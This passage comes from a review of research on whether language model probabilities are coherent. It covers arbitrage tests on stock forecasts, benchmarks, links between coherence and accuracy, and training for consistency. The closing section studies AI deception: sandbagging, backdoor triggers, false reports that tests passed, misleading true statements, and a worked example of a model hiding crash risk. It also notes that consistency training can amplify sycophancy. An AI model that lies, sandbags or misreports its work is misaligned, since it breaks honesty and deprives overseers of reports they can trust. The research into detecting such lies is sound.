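In another version, the prompt showed two stocks, and Andrews and Sarkar asked 14 questions about each. Adding 16 questions about both stocks together, such as whether both would fall below −1, raised the profit by 0.0024, which was more than the total profit in the original test.

Longer lists give the bettor more opportunities to profit, so another comparison used lists of equal length. Each list had eight statements: the four bins for stock A, and four statements about A and B together. In the linked lists, the four joint statements covered every way for A to land in one bin, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that bin. In the dispersed lists, each joint statement involved a different bin for A, so no such equation applied. The bettor's profit was 0.00097 higher on average with the linked lists. In a similar comparison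 using two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021.

In the comparison of two stocks, each joint statement appears equally often in linked and dispersed lists, so the result does not show that linked questions are harder for the model. The extra equation in the linked lists exposes errors that looser relations would miss. A tester who chooses weakly related questions will therefore make a model look more coherent than it is.

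Small changes to the prompt could matter more than the choice of list. Andrews and Sarkar tested prompts that included one of seven remarks from the person asking, none of which should have made the answers less coherent. At least six of the seven clearly increased the arbitrage profit available against GPT-OSS-120B, including remarks that the person had drunk coffee that morning and that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from a remark expressing optimism and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of about 70%.

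The last effect could arise if the model moves every answer slightly towards 70%. Suppose it would otherwise give 20% to a statement and 80% to its negation. Moving each a tenth of the way towards 70% gives 25% and 79%, which add up to 104%. That alone allows a profit of 0.02, ten times the average in the original test. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this explanation, and it would not account for the coffee result.

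Relevant information did not reliably improve consistency either. Giving the model a count of past returns in each bin lowered the profit, but telling it to do this count itself, start from the resulting proportions and then apply its judgement raised the profit considerably. So did adding the company's name and a recent news headline. A plausible reason is that a table of counts gives all 14 answers the same starting point, while judgement and news allow the answers to vary more independently.

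### One prompt or separate sessions

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B almost disappeared. The remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. A model that is given all the questions at once can choose four probabilities for the bins that add up to 1, then get the other ten answers by addition. The results will be coherent whether or not the four probabilities are sensible.

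Putting more questions in a prompt helps only if the statements they ask about constrain each other. Asking about a statement and its negation together lowered the profit, but asking about two less closely related statements raised it.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar difference with questions about world events. It used ten pairs of a statement and its negation, ten pairs of paraphrases, and ten series of six questions with rising or falling thresholds. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the cases. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the questions followed each other in one conversation, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma-4-31B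 had one violation in 30 cases.

The rates for separate conversations may make the errors seem larger than they are, because any deviation counted, however small, and a series of six questions has 15 pairs that can be in the wrong order. Similarly, the probe readings in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* almost never satisfied every inequality, but most needed only modest adjustments to become coherent.

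These results suggest that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but do not do so automatically when answering questions one at a time. They seem to produce a new estimate for each question instead of calculating every answer from one fixed set of weights on the atoms. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) offers one reason the estimates may conflict. Models are more suggestible about claims on which they have little information, so they tend to give such claims too much credence. If a model does this for each of several competing claims, its probabilities for them will add up to more than 1. To correct this, the paper proposes asking about several alternatives separately and dividing each answer by the total.

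*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests testing a model within one fixed role, because it is unclear whether a model that plays two different roles should give the same probabilities in both. The answers about stocks should still agree across sessions, since every session gave the model the same role of forecaster and the same data.

Someone who needs coherent probabilities for a short list of statements should therefore ask for all of them at once, or ask only for the atoms' probabilities and calculate the rest. A consistency score based on answers from separate sessions is more relevant for a public service, where different users ask related questions and act on the answers without comparing them.

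### Questions with factual answers

CoherenceBench tests whether a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions follows the rules of probability. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model for the probability that its answer was right, compared the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False" when checking the answer, and counted how often it gave the same answer in 16 attempts. The main tests used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters.

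Stated probabilities and the true-or-false method both gave scores close to 1 for almost everything. The model's confidence in its different answers to one question should add up to 1. On 1,500 short factual questions, the total differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 for stated probabilities and 4.1 for the true-or-false method, so the model was nearly certain of several incompatible answers. Counting repeated answers can't produce this error, because the answers' shares always add up to 1.

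The most quoted result comes from two-step questions, such as where the director of *Fight Club* was born. Matta and colleagues compared the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second step alone, after telling it the correct answer to the first. They argue that the second step is logically easier, so confidence should not fall. Confidence fell in 31% of cases when they measured it by repeated answers. It fell in as few as 4.9% when they used the scores the model gave its own answers, but only because nearly all those scores were close to 1.

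But a coherent model could also show such a fall in confidence. For example, a model might wrongly believe that Steven Spielberg directed *Fight Club* and be sure that he was born in Cincinnati. It would then confidently answer "Cincinnati" when asked where the film's director was born. If told that the director was David Fincher, it might be much less sure of the birthplace. These credences do not conflict, because they concern two different people's birthplaces. The 31% therefore includes both incoherence and confident mistakes about the first step, and the published figures do not separate them.

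The same problem affects a second test, which compares confidence in the full answer with the product of the confidences in the two steps. The average difference was 0.26. The temperature of 0.5 may also have contributed to both results by favouring the model's most common answers. Rewording a question changed the model's confidence by 0.16 on average, which is a clearer sign of inconsistency.

In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou also tried to reduce inconsistency through training. They penalised a model for the Dutch books that a bettor could make against it on four kinds of question. This improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on questions unlike those used in training.

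### Probabilities of words

The ProbCT tests examine base models, which have learned to predict text but were not trained further to answer questions. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, generated statements from databases of facts and used a language model to remove faulty or unnatural ones. This left roughly 500 to 1,000 examples for each of five relations. Several of the researchers then checked 50 random examples by hand and judged most of them good.

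The study measured the probability of each statement's last word given the words before it. It tested 12 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. A model passes an example if it satisfies the relation better than it would by giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

| Relation | Example | Examples passed, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 45.2% to 82.8% |
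| Chain of two facts | A golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, so a golden retriever is a mammal | 35.2% to 81.0% |
| Negation | A golden retriever either is or is not a dog | 15.9% to 23.1% |
| Exclusive categories | A golden retriever is a mammal or a reptile, not both | 48.7% to 68.2% |
| Exclusive places | Paris is in France or Germany, not both | 9.1% to 31.5% |

The pass mark for an implication is lenient. A model passes when p × (1 − q) is below 0.25, where p is the probability it gives the premise and q the probability it gives the conclusion. Coherence requires q to be at least p, so p × (1 − q) is at most p × (1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25. Coherent probabilities therefore pass unless both are exactly 0.5. Some incoherent ones also pass, such as 0.2 for the premise and 0 for the conclusion, so a pass is weaker evidence of coherence than a failure is of incoherence.

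Larger models often did worse on implications. In the Gemma-3 family, the pass rate fell from 79.7% for the smallest model to 45.2% for the largest. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason less well. The pass rate probably falls because people usually call a golden retriever a dog and rarely a mammal, so a model that predicts text better will favour "dog" more strongly, even though both words make the sentence true.

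Richardson and colleagues try to correct for this kind of competition by raising a word's odds when many other words could also fit. The correction is needed because even suitable words can have tiny probabilities. In one small model, "airplane" had a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an". This was about 170 times its probability after "A computer is an", so the model clearly distinguished the two contexts. But the correction depends on how many words could fit, so it doesn't account for people preferring one true word to another. The ProbCT results are therefore good evidence about how base models predict words but weak evidence about how coherent a model's credences are.

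### "Probably", "might" and "must"

Hasan and colleagues tested whether models recognise the rules of probability when probabilities are expressed in words instead of numbers. Their benchmark, published in July 2026, has 14,320 yes-or-no questions based on ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. One valid pattern infers "probably A" from "probably A and B". An invalid one infers "probably both" from "probably A" and "probably B", which fails because two statements can each have a probability of 0.6 while the probability that both are true is only 0.2.

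Many of the 29 models mostly gave the same answer regardless of the question. Qwen3-0.6B was right on 54.8% of questions by nearly always answering yes. To detect this, Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately on questions where yes is correct and questions where no is correct, and used the lower figure as its score. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5. The best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.675, although its overall accuracy was 81.8%.

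Part of the difficulty comes from the wording of the questions. Half of them contained a negation, and accuracy fell to 29.2% for those that began "Does it not follow that". In an additional comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 78.5% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but on only 17.5% of those that used "not correct" or "not valid". English speakers usually ask a question like "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" to invite agreement, and a yes means that it is correct, but the benchmark counts that answer as wrong.

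The bias towards one answer does not depend on negated questions. Without them, only ten of the 29 models scored above 0.5. But the strongest models did well on negated questions. Gemma 4 31B answered about 98% of both the valid and the invalid inferences correctly. Hasan and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results probably understate what the models can do when they reason first.

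### What the tests leave unmeasured

Most of these tests compare only two or three statements at a time, so they can't detect a conflict that appears only in a larger group. With four bins for one stock on one day, there are only 14 statements that are neither certain nor impossible, so Andrews and Sarkar could cover them all. Two stocks have 16 combinations of bins and 65,534 such statements, and Andrews and Sarkar's 44 questions about two stocks cover less than 0.1% of them.

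None of the tests estimates how a model would do on combinations it was not asked about. For two stocks, such an estimate would be fairly easy to get. The 16 joint questions cover the probability of every atom, and if the model's answers to them are coherent, the right answer to any other question is a sum of those answers. A tester could draw a few hundred of the remaining statements at random and compare the model's answers with the sums. If 300 random statements showed no error above a chosen size, the tester could be 95% confident that at most 1% of all the statements had one. This method would not work with fifty basic statements, because nobody can ask for the probability of every atom.

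The tests also cover a narrow range of subjects. Andrews and Sarkar point out that their results concern stock returns and may not hold elsewhere. They varied the prompt only for GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose because it looked unusually coherent in early trials. They do not know whether the 15 models would rank the same with another prompt, or whether irrelevant remarks affect less coherent models as much.

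A model can also pass a consistency test by avoiding definite answers. Mohammad and Hasan note in *Coherence Under Commitment* that a model that never judges a statement proved or refuted will never contradict itself about negation, but is useless for reasoning. They therefore measure how often a model gives a definite answer as well as how consistent it is.

The tests of language models described here used questions chosen in advance, so they measure how often a model fails on those questions. They don't measure how badly it could fail if someone searched for the questions it handles worst, as Fluri and colleagues did with chess positions.

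## Whether incoherence reveals a lack of ability

One argument for using consistency tests to measure forecasting skill is that a good forecaster answers every question from one picture of the world. That picture amounts to one set of weights on the atoms, so credences that come from it are coherent. A forecaster with incoherent credences therefore lacks such a picture and probably forecasts less well. If this is right, a tester could rank forecasters on questions about 2040 without waiting for the answers.

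The second step is a mathematical fact, as long as the forecaster reports the credences without rounding or random error. The first step is more doubtful, because a good forecast may combine several pictures. Suppose two experts have coherent but very different credences, and a forecaster averages them question by question:

| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
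| Second expert | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The averages break the product rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. They score 0.03 on the arbitrage measure of Paleka and colleagues, three times the threshold for failing a check. But the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the experts' Brier scores, so averaging is a sensible way to forecast. A program that searches the web separately for each question may do something similar, because each answer draws on different evidence.

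Even where incoherence is a fault, it may be a minor one. If a statement is true, a forecaster with a credence of 0.9 in it and 0.2 in its negation has a Brier score of 0.025. A coherent forecaster with 0.5 in each scores 0.25, which is ten times worse. The dominance theorem implies only that the first forecaster could have scored slightly better. The argument therefore supports at most a tendency for incoherent forecasters to be less accurate, and only data can show how strong that tendency is.

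### Ten checks compared with accuracy

Paleka and colleagues measured consistency and accuracy on questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The models, now old, were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1. They tested several with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and treated each combination of model and prompt as a separate forecaster.

They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, all resolved between May and mid-August 2024. For a second set, a language model wrote questions from news articles about events in July and August 2024. News articles mostly report things that happened, so most answers would be yes. To reduce this bias, a model changed the names or other key details in some questions. An AI search service then looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5% in their tests. They used 1,000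 of these questions.

GPT-4o combined the questions into logically related groups, such as a question about each of two events and a third about whether both happen. Random combinations can be absurd, like a question about SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows. A model therefore scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the best 200 were kept for each check. A model also rejected groups whose wording did not match the intended logical relation. Most forecasters answered 500 groups of questions for each of the ten checks, one question at a time.

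The table gives the correlation between the forecasters' average arbitrage scores and their average Brier scores. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column shows which checks a forecaster passes by answering 50% to every question.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news | 50% to everything passes |
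|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule for conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Product rule with three statements | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| "A or B" split into A and "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Range for "and" | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Equation linking "and" and "or" | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
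| Weighted average of conditional credences | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Range for "or" | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 | |

On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster fails by always answering 50% have the three highest correlations. On the other set, two of those three have the two highest. One likely reason is that a poor forecaster who stays close to 50% does well on the remaining checks without knowing anything. A forecaster who moves further from 50% may even do worse on them, because the arbitrage measure penalises the same error more heavily when credences are near 0 or 1. That could explain the negative correlation for negation, although −0.36 across so few forecasters could easily be chance.

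The last row, included for comparison, uses the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting. Consistency tracked accuracy a little better than exam results did, and the advantage was larger with the frequentist measure, whose combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. But the plotted results cover only 14 forecasters for one set and 12 for the other. With 14 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9, and these forecasters were not independent, since several used the same model. We therefore cannot conclude from these data that a consistency test predicts accuracy better than an exam does. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

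Contradictions can directly account for only part of the differences in accuracy. On negation pairs from the forecasting sites, o1-mini had an average arbitrage score of 0.07. The score for each pair is at least the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the two credences. Making the credences consistent, by averaging the first with 1 minus the second, lowers the average Brier score by a quarter of that squared difference. This would have lowered o1-mini's Brier score by at most about 0.018, while the forecasters' scores on this set ranged from roughly 0.17 to 0.23. If incoherence is a good guide to accuracy, this is mostly because it is a symptom of something else, such as missing knowledge.

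### A repair that did not improve accuracy

If incoherence is mainly a symptom, removing it should not help much. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program they call ArbitrageForecaster, which they built around GPT-4o-mini. To answer a question, the program does the following:

1. It writes the related questions needed for a check, such as the negation.
2. It asks the model for a credence in each.
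3. It finds the prices to which an arbitrageur would move these credences.
4. It returns the new price for the original question.

The program's answers can still be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive rewordings of one question. The program combines the first two answers to return about 0.55 for the first wording, but combines the last two to return about 0.65 for the second. Applying the program to its own output brings the answers closer together, but when it uses negation, each extra round doubles the number of questions, so four rounds need 16 answers from the model.

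The repair worked on the checks it targeted. Violations of the negation rule fell the most, followed by those of the paraphrase rule, and extra rounds helped further. But accuracy and results on the other checks did not reliably improve.

This result is compatible with the dominance theorem, because the theorem concerns the total score for a set of credences and the program returns only one of them. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.3 to its negation, and the program moves these to about 0.82 and 0.18. If the statement is true, the total squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.06, but the answer the user sees becomes less accurate, moving from 0.9 to 0.82. If the statement is false, even the total squared error gets worse, rising from 1.30 to 1.35. This can happen because the program uses prices that guarantee a better logarithmic score but not a better Brier score, which is based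 on squared error.

### Nine research agents

*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a more recent study by FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasting, compares nine agents built on 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All nine answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions, whose outcomes were already known. For each forecast, an agent spent several minutes reading dozens of pages from a frozen copy of the web that contained nothing from after the forecast date.

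These agents rarely broke the basic rules of probability, so FutureSearch looked for a looser kind of inconsistency. In FutureSearch's example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. The two numbers are coherent, but they imply an implausibly high chance, about 88%, that Russia will invade Austria if it invades any European country other than Ukraine. A language model reviewed each agent's forecasts in date order, looked for conflicts of this kind, and revised the numbers. FutureSearch measured inconsistency as the average amount by which the model changed a forecast.

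Of the nine agents, the reviewer changed the Opus 5 agent's forecasts the least, by 0.96 percentage points per question, and the Claude Sonnet 5 agent's the most, by 2.04 points. The Opus 5 agent was also the most accurate, and the Claude Sonnet 5 agent the least. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The consistency measure distinguished 26 of the 36 possible pairs of agents with statistical confidence, compared with 22 for the Brier score.

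Brier scores are noisy because they depend on which events happened to occur. A consistency score avoids that noise, so it can distinguish between more pairs of models, but this doesn't make it a better guide to skill. A precise measure of something only loosely related to skill would also distinguish between many pairs.

A more serious problem is that the reviewer judges plausibility as well as logic. To revise the Austria forecast, it has to estimate how likely Russia is to attack Austria compared with other countries. The distance it moves a forecast therefore depends partly on how far the agent's forecast is from the reviewer's own estimate. If the reviewer's estimates are good, forecasts that differ from them will tend to be wrong, even if an agent's forecasts are perfectly consistent with each other. FutureSearch could separate the two effects by counting only the revisions that the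 rules of probability require, but its agents break those rules so rarely that few might remain. Andrews and Sarkar's rank correlation of 0.91 does not have this problem, because they scored only logical conflicts.

The revisions improved the Brier score of all nine agents, but only slightly. The four statistically significant improvements ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0031, and the other five from 0.0003 to 0.0014. Among agents this close in ability, 0.003 is about the gap between second and fourth place. The agents with the most inconsistent forecasts generally gained the most. This looks better than the result for ArbitrageForecaster, but a reviewer with its own knowledge can improve a forecast in ways that a purely logical repair cannot.

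FutureSearch also developed the repair method it was testing, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Several of the nine agents run the same underlying model with different software, so there are fewer than nine independent cases. Opus 5, which ranked first on both measures, has training data that runs closer to the questions' dates than any other agent's. FutureSearch tested whether the model had already been exposed to the outcomes and found no sign of it.

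### Coherence in human forecasters

Psychologists and statisticians were using coherence to decide whose forecasts to trust long before language models could forecast. They ask each person several related questions, measure how incoherent the answers are, and give more weight to the more coherent people when averaging. Wang and colleagues tried this in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), using nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by their likely credibility gave significantly more accurate results than weighting everyone equally. Karvetski and colleagues report improvements of up to 30% over a simple average in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013).

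An experiment by Karvetski and colleagues helps explain why this works. They had 58 psychology students rate four statements on each of 60 topics. For the first moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. About half of the students rated each topic's four statements one after another. The rest rated one statement from every topic before returning to the first topic for another, so related statements were about 60 apart.

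In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the data. They first made every student's answers coherent, so any further gain had to come from giving some students more weight than others. Weighting by coherence still cut the average error by up to 21.4%. It helped more when related statements were far apart, even though coherence is harder then. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give coherent answers without remembering the earlier ones. Someone who is guessing might give 0.6 to Armstrong, 0.3 to Aldrin and, an hour later, 0.7 to "one of the two", which should be 0.9. When the statements appear together, the guesser can make them agree by arithmetic.

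The same reasoning applies to language models, so coherence is better evidence about a model's knowledge when related questions are asked in separate conversations than when they share a prompt.

The students' coherence was much less useful as a measure of general ability. When Collins and colleagues weighted each answer by the student's coherence on the other 59 topics, the error fell only in the group with separated statements, and not consistently. Coherent answers about the moon landing suggest that a person knows about that topic, but are weak evidence that the person knows about others. A model's incoherence on stock returns may likewise be weak evidence about the quality of its election forecasts.

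A student can also be coherent without knowing the answers. One who answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation check, and one who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon passes every check. Giving nearly all the weight to the most coherent people worked well on average, but it gave poor results when those people were confidently wrong.

Some earlier studies found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that those studies were too small, and that their measure of coherence let errors in opposite directions cancel out. They also note that superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, did better than other participants on tests of logical coherence.

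In some tasks, coherence contributes directly to accuracy. In another set of experiments, 2,858 people were given some probabilities about two invented species of turtle and had to work out the rest. Bayes' theorem determined the right answers, so anyone who violated it was also wrong. Coherence is nearly the whole skill in such a task, but it is at most a small part of the skill of forecasting an election.

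### Model size and Bayes' theorem

If general ability makes models more coherent, larger models should be more coherent than smaller ones from the same developer. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this for one kind of coherence, how models change their credences when they receive evidence. For two possibilities c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' theorem requires

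P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x) = [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] × [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)]

In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". They used the probabilities the model gave to the relevant words to measure each of the six probabilities separately. They then compared the change in the log odds with the change implied by the model's own probabilities for the evidence. The score was the correlation between the two across 6,460 cases.

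| Model | Parameters, billions | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 |
| GPT-2, largest | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3, smaller | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3, larger | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5, smaller | 3.09 | 0.667 | 0.390 |
| Qwen 2.5, larger | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 |

Larger models generally had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.906 between the score and the logarithm of model size across all the models tested. The score also correlated positively with results on all six standard ability tests, though only four of the correlations were significant.

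The models were still far from coherent. A perfectly coherent model would have a slope of 1, and none reached half of that. If the evidence is four times as likely for an Austen reader as for a Shakespeare reader, the odds on Austen should quadruple. With a slope of 0.482, they would not quite double. Correlation does not measure this kind of error, so a model that always moved its odds a tenth as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation.

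Imran and colleagues tested only base models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and they caution against extending the trend to larger models or models with further training. They also note that word probabilities may not reflect the beliefs a model would act on. In the ProbCT tests, the larger Gemma models did worse than the smaller ones on the rule for implications. Ability and coherence often increase together, but not for every rule or every way of measuring credences.

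### Separating coherence from general ability

All of these comparisons between models have the same weakness. A newer or larger model usually knows more, follows instructions better and makes fewer arithmetic errors, and any of these could improve both its forecasts and its consistency. A tester who already knows that one model is two generations newer than another learns little from its lower incoherence score.

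A consistency test would be more valuable if it could identify the better forecaster among models with similar results on other tests. FutureSearch's comparison comes closest to testing this, because most of its agents are nearly equal in accuracy. But this also makes those agents hard to rank by accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether the consistency measure ranks them correctly.

A better design would compare a single model's answers with each other. The tester would ask the model about several hundred events, measure its incoherence on each one, and check whether the most incoherent groups of answers had the largest errors. The model's general ability would be the same throughout, so it could not explain a link between incoherence and error. The students' data support such a link, since coherence on a topic was a much better guide to accuracy on that topic than coherence on other topics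 was. The tester would also have to compare questions to which the model gave similar probabilities, because a model that gives 50% to a question it finds hard will have a large error and may have very little incoherence.

### Coherence as a training target

Training a model to forecast better can make it more coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles and trained Qwen3 models on the outcomes, with a reward that combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score. The reward did not measure consistency, but the trained models did much better on consistency tests on long-term predictions, as one would expect if better forecasting brings coherence.

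An advantage of training a model to be coherent is that it doesn't require outcomes. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty during training. If training brought the penalty to zero, the answers would be coherent, and the trainer would not have to specify which probability distribution the model should have. Andrews suggests using a second model to look for questions on which the first still gives incoherent answers, and wording each question in several ways.

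But the penalty does not distinguish a good distribution from a bad one, so Andrews recommends using it only alongside other training signals. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a true statement and 0.3 to its negation, which allows an arbitrage profit of 0.1. Lowering the negation's probability to 0.1 or the statement's to 0.7 would remove the profit, and the penalty favors neither change. But lowering the negation's probability cuts the total squared error from 0.10 to 0.02, while lowering the statement's raises it to 0.18.

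The same ambiguity arises when a model's words contradict its actions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method for training a model so that its descriptions of its own behaviour match what it does. If a model's stated rule is to refuse some request but the model complies with the request, the training may make the model consistent either by making it refuse or by relaxing the stated rule.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for consistency as a general goal of training. They point out that ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect faults that appear only when one compares answers. One of their proposals is to maximise

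ordinary training objective + λ × consistency

where λ sets how much consistency counts. They acknowledge that the second term has degenerate solutions, such as a model that becomes so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. Their remedy is to keep the first term, which rewards helpful and specific answers, or to limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. They leave open how much ability a model might lose in tasks that benefit from flexibility.

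Dragonevskiy's training runs support both the concern and the remedy, because the collapse in accuracy mostly disappeared once he also rewarded correct answers. Pres and colleagues cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) for the finding that consistency training can also amplify an existing fault, sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user), in models built to study such problems. Consistency training needs no correct answers, so it can reward a model for agreeing with itself on a wrong one.

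Errors in the logical relations would also do more damage in training than in testing. Pres and colleagues suggest using language models to construct related questions and judge whether the answers fit together. Suppose such a judge treated Elon Musk's removal as chief executive of Tesla and his staying in the job as the only two possibilities. In a test, this mistake would only lower a coherent model's score, but in training it would penalize the model until it stopped allowing for his resignation.

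Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest training against an opponent that chooses the checks the model is most likely to fail, because they expect a wide variety of checks to be difficult to pass without a consistent model of the world. But a consistent model of the world can still be inaccurate. A program that calculated every credence from a weak language model's guesses about the atoms would pass all ten checks and forecast no better than those guesses allow.

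The correlations between consistency and accuracy come mostly from models that were not trained to pass these checks, and they may not hold for models that were. A developer who trains for coherence can hold back some kinds of check for testing, but passing those would show only that the coherence extends to new rules. To find out whether the forecasts have improved, the developer still needs to test the model on questions with known outcomes.

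## Whether incoherence reveals dishonesty

People may contradict themselves because they don't know an answer, or because they know it and are lying. Looking for inconsistencies is an old way to catch human liars, and *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that it could also work on language models. If it does, a tester could use consistency checks to catch a model that hides what it knows, even on questions that nobody else can answer.

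### What counts as a lie

Because "deception" usually implies an intention, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for knowing falsehoods instead. A reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts a statement that the model believes to be false, given the conversation so far. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

- The conversation establishes the fact. For example, a tool reports that a test failed, and the model then tells the user that it passed.
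- The model gives one answer under some pressure or incentive and the opposite answer once the tester removes the pressure.
- The model did well in training on text that it could only have predicted by absorbing the fact.

Anyone who reads the transcript can see that the report about the test is false. Consistency checks would be more useful when readers can't tell from the transcript whether the model is being honest, such as when it denies having a hidden goal.

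Whether a model is lying depends on what it believes, not on whether its answer is true. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia lies if it answers "Canberra" to mislead the user, even though the answer is right, and only makes a mistake if it answers "Sydney" in good faith. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore count a wrong answer as a lie only if the same model gives the right one when asked normally. Similarly, a model lies about a credence if it reports 5% when its credence is 50%.

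Role-play is harder to classify as honest or dishonest. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions such as "You are a staunch flat-earther". They count the resulting falsehoods as lies because they contradict what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, and because users see the same false claims whatever the cause. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, point out in *Did you lie?* that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the role's beliefs, and so not be lying. The answers a model gives as a flat-earther may also agree with each other and conflict only with what it says outside the role.

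Deliberate underperformance is not always lying either. Cooney and colleagues trained models to answer maths questions badly in English but normally in other languages. If such a model works out the right answer and gives a different one, it knowingly says something false. If it never tries to work out the answer, it may have no belief to contradict, although it would still be lying if it claimed to have done its best. Smith and Chughtai (2025) raise a related doubt about models trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase. These models may be deceiving strategically or only carrying out a conditioned reflex.

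A model can also deceive without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead people with statements that are not false. No consistency check would detect this if the model honestly reported its credence in each statement.

### The argument from lying to incoherence

The case for treating incoherence as a sign of lying has four premises:

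1. Honest answers are nearly coherent, because they all describe one set of beliefs.
2. A lie conflicts with honest answers to related questions, so the liar has to change those answers too.
3. Changing all of them is costly.
4. A questioner can find an answer that the liar left unchanged.

Suppose a model's credences for the four bins of a stock's return are 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, from lowest to highest. To hide the risk of a crash, it reports 5% for the lowest bin. If it answers honestly about the other three, its reported probabilities add up to only 85%. It can move the missing 15% to the next bin, but then it has to change its answers to all 8 of the 14 possible questions that cover exactly one of those two bins. If it leaves any of those answers unchanged, its answers will contradict each other.

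### Telling lies from ordinary incoherence

The first premise is doubtful because ordinary models often contradict themselves when they have no reason to lie. A single failed check is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. A tester could instead measure whether a model fails more checks on a suspect topic than when it is honest.

Suppose an honest model fails 20% of checks and a lying one fails 25%, which means that the lies break one in sixteen of the checks the model would otherwise have passed. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of catching a liar. The number of independent checks needed is about

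n = [(1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 1.282 × √(0.25 × 0.75)) / 0.05]² ≈ 590

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the numbers of standard deviations that leave 5% and 10% in one tail of a bell curve. On average, an honest model would fail 118 of the 590 checks and a lying one about 148, so the tester would raise the alarm at anything above 134.

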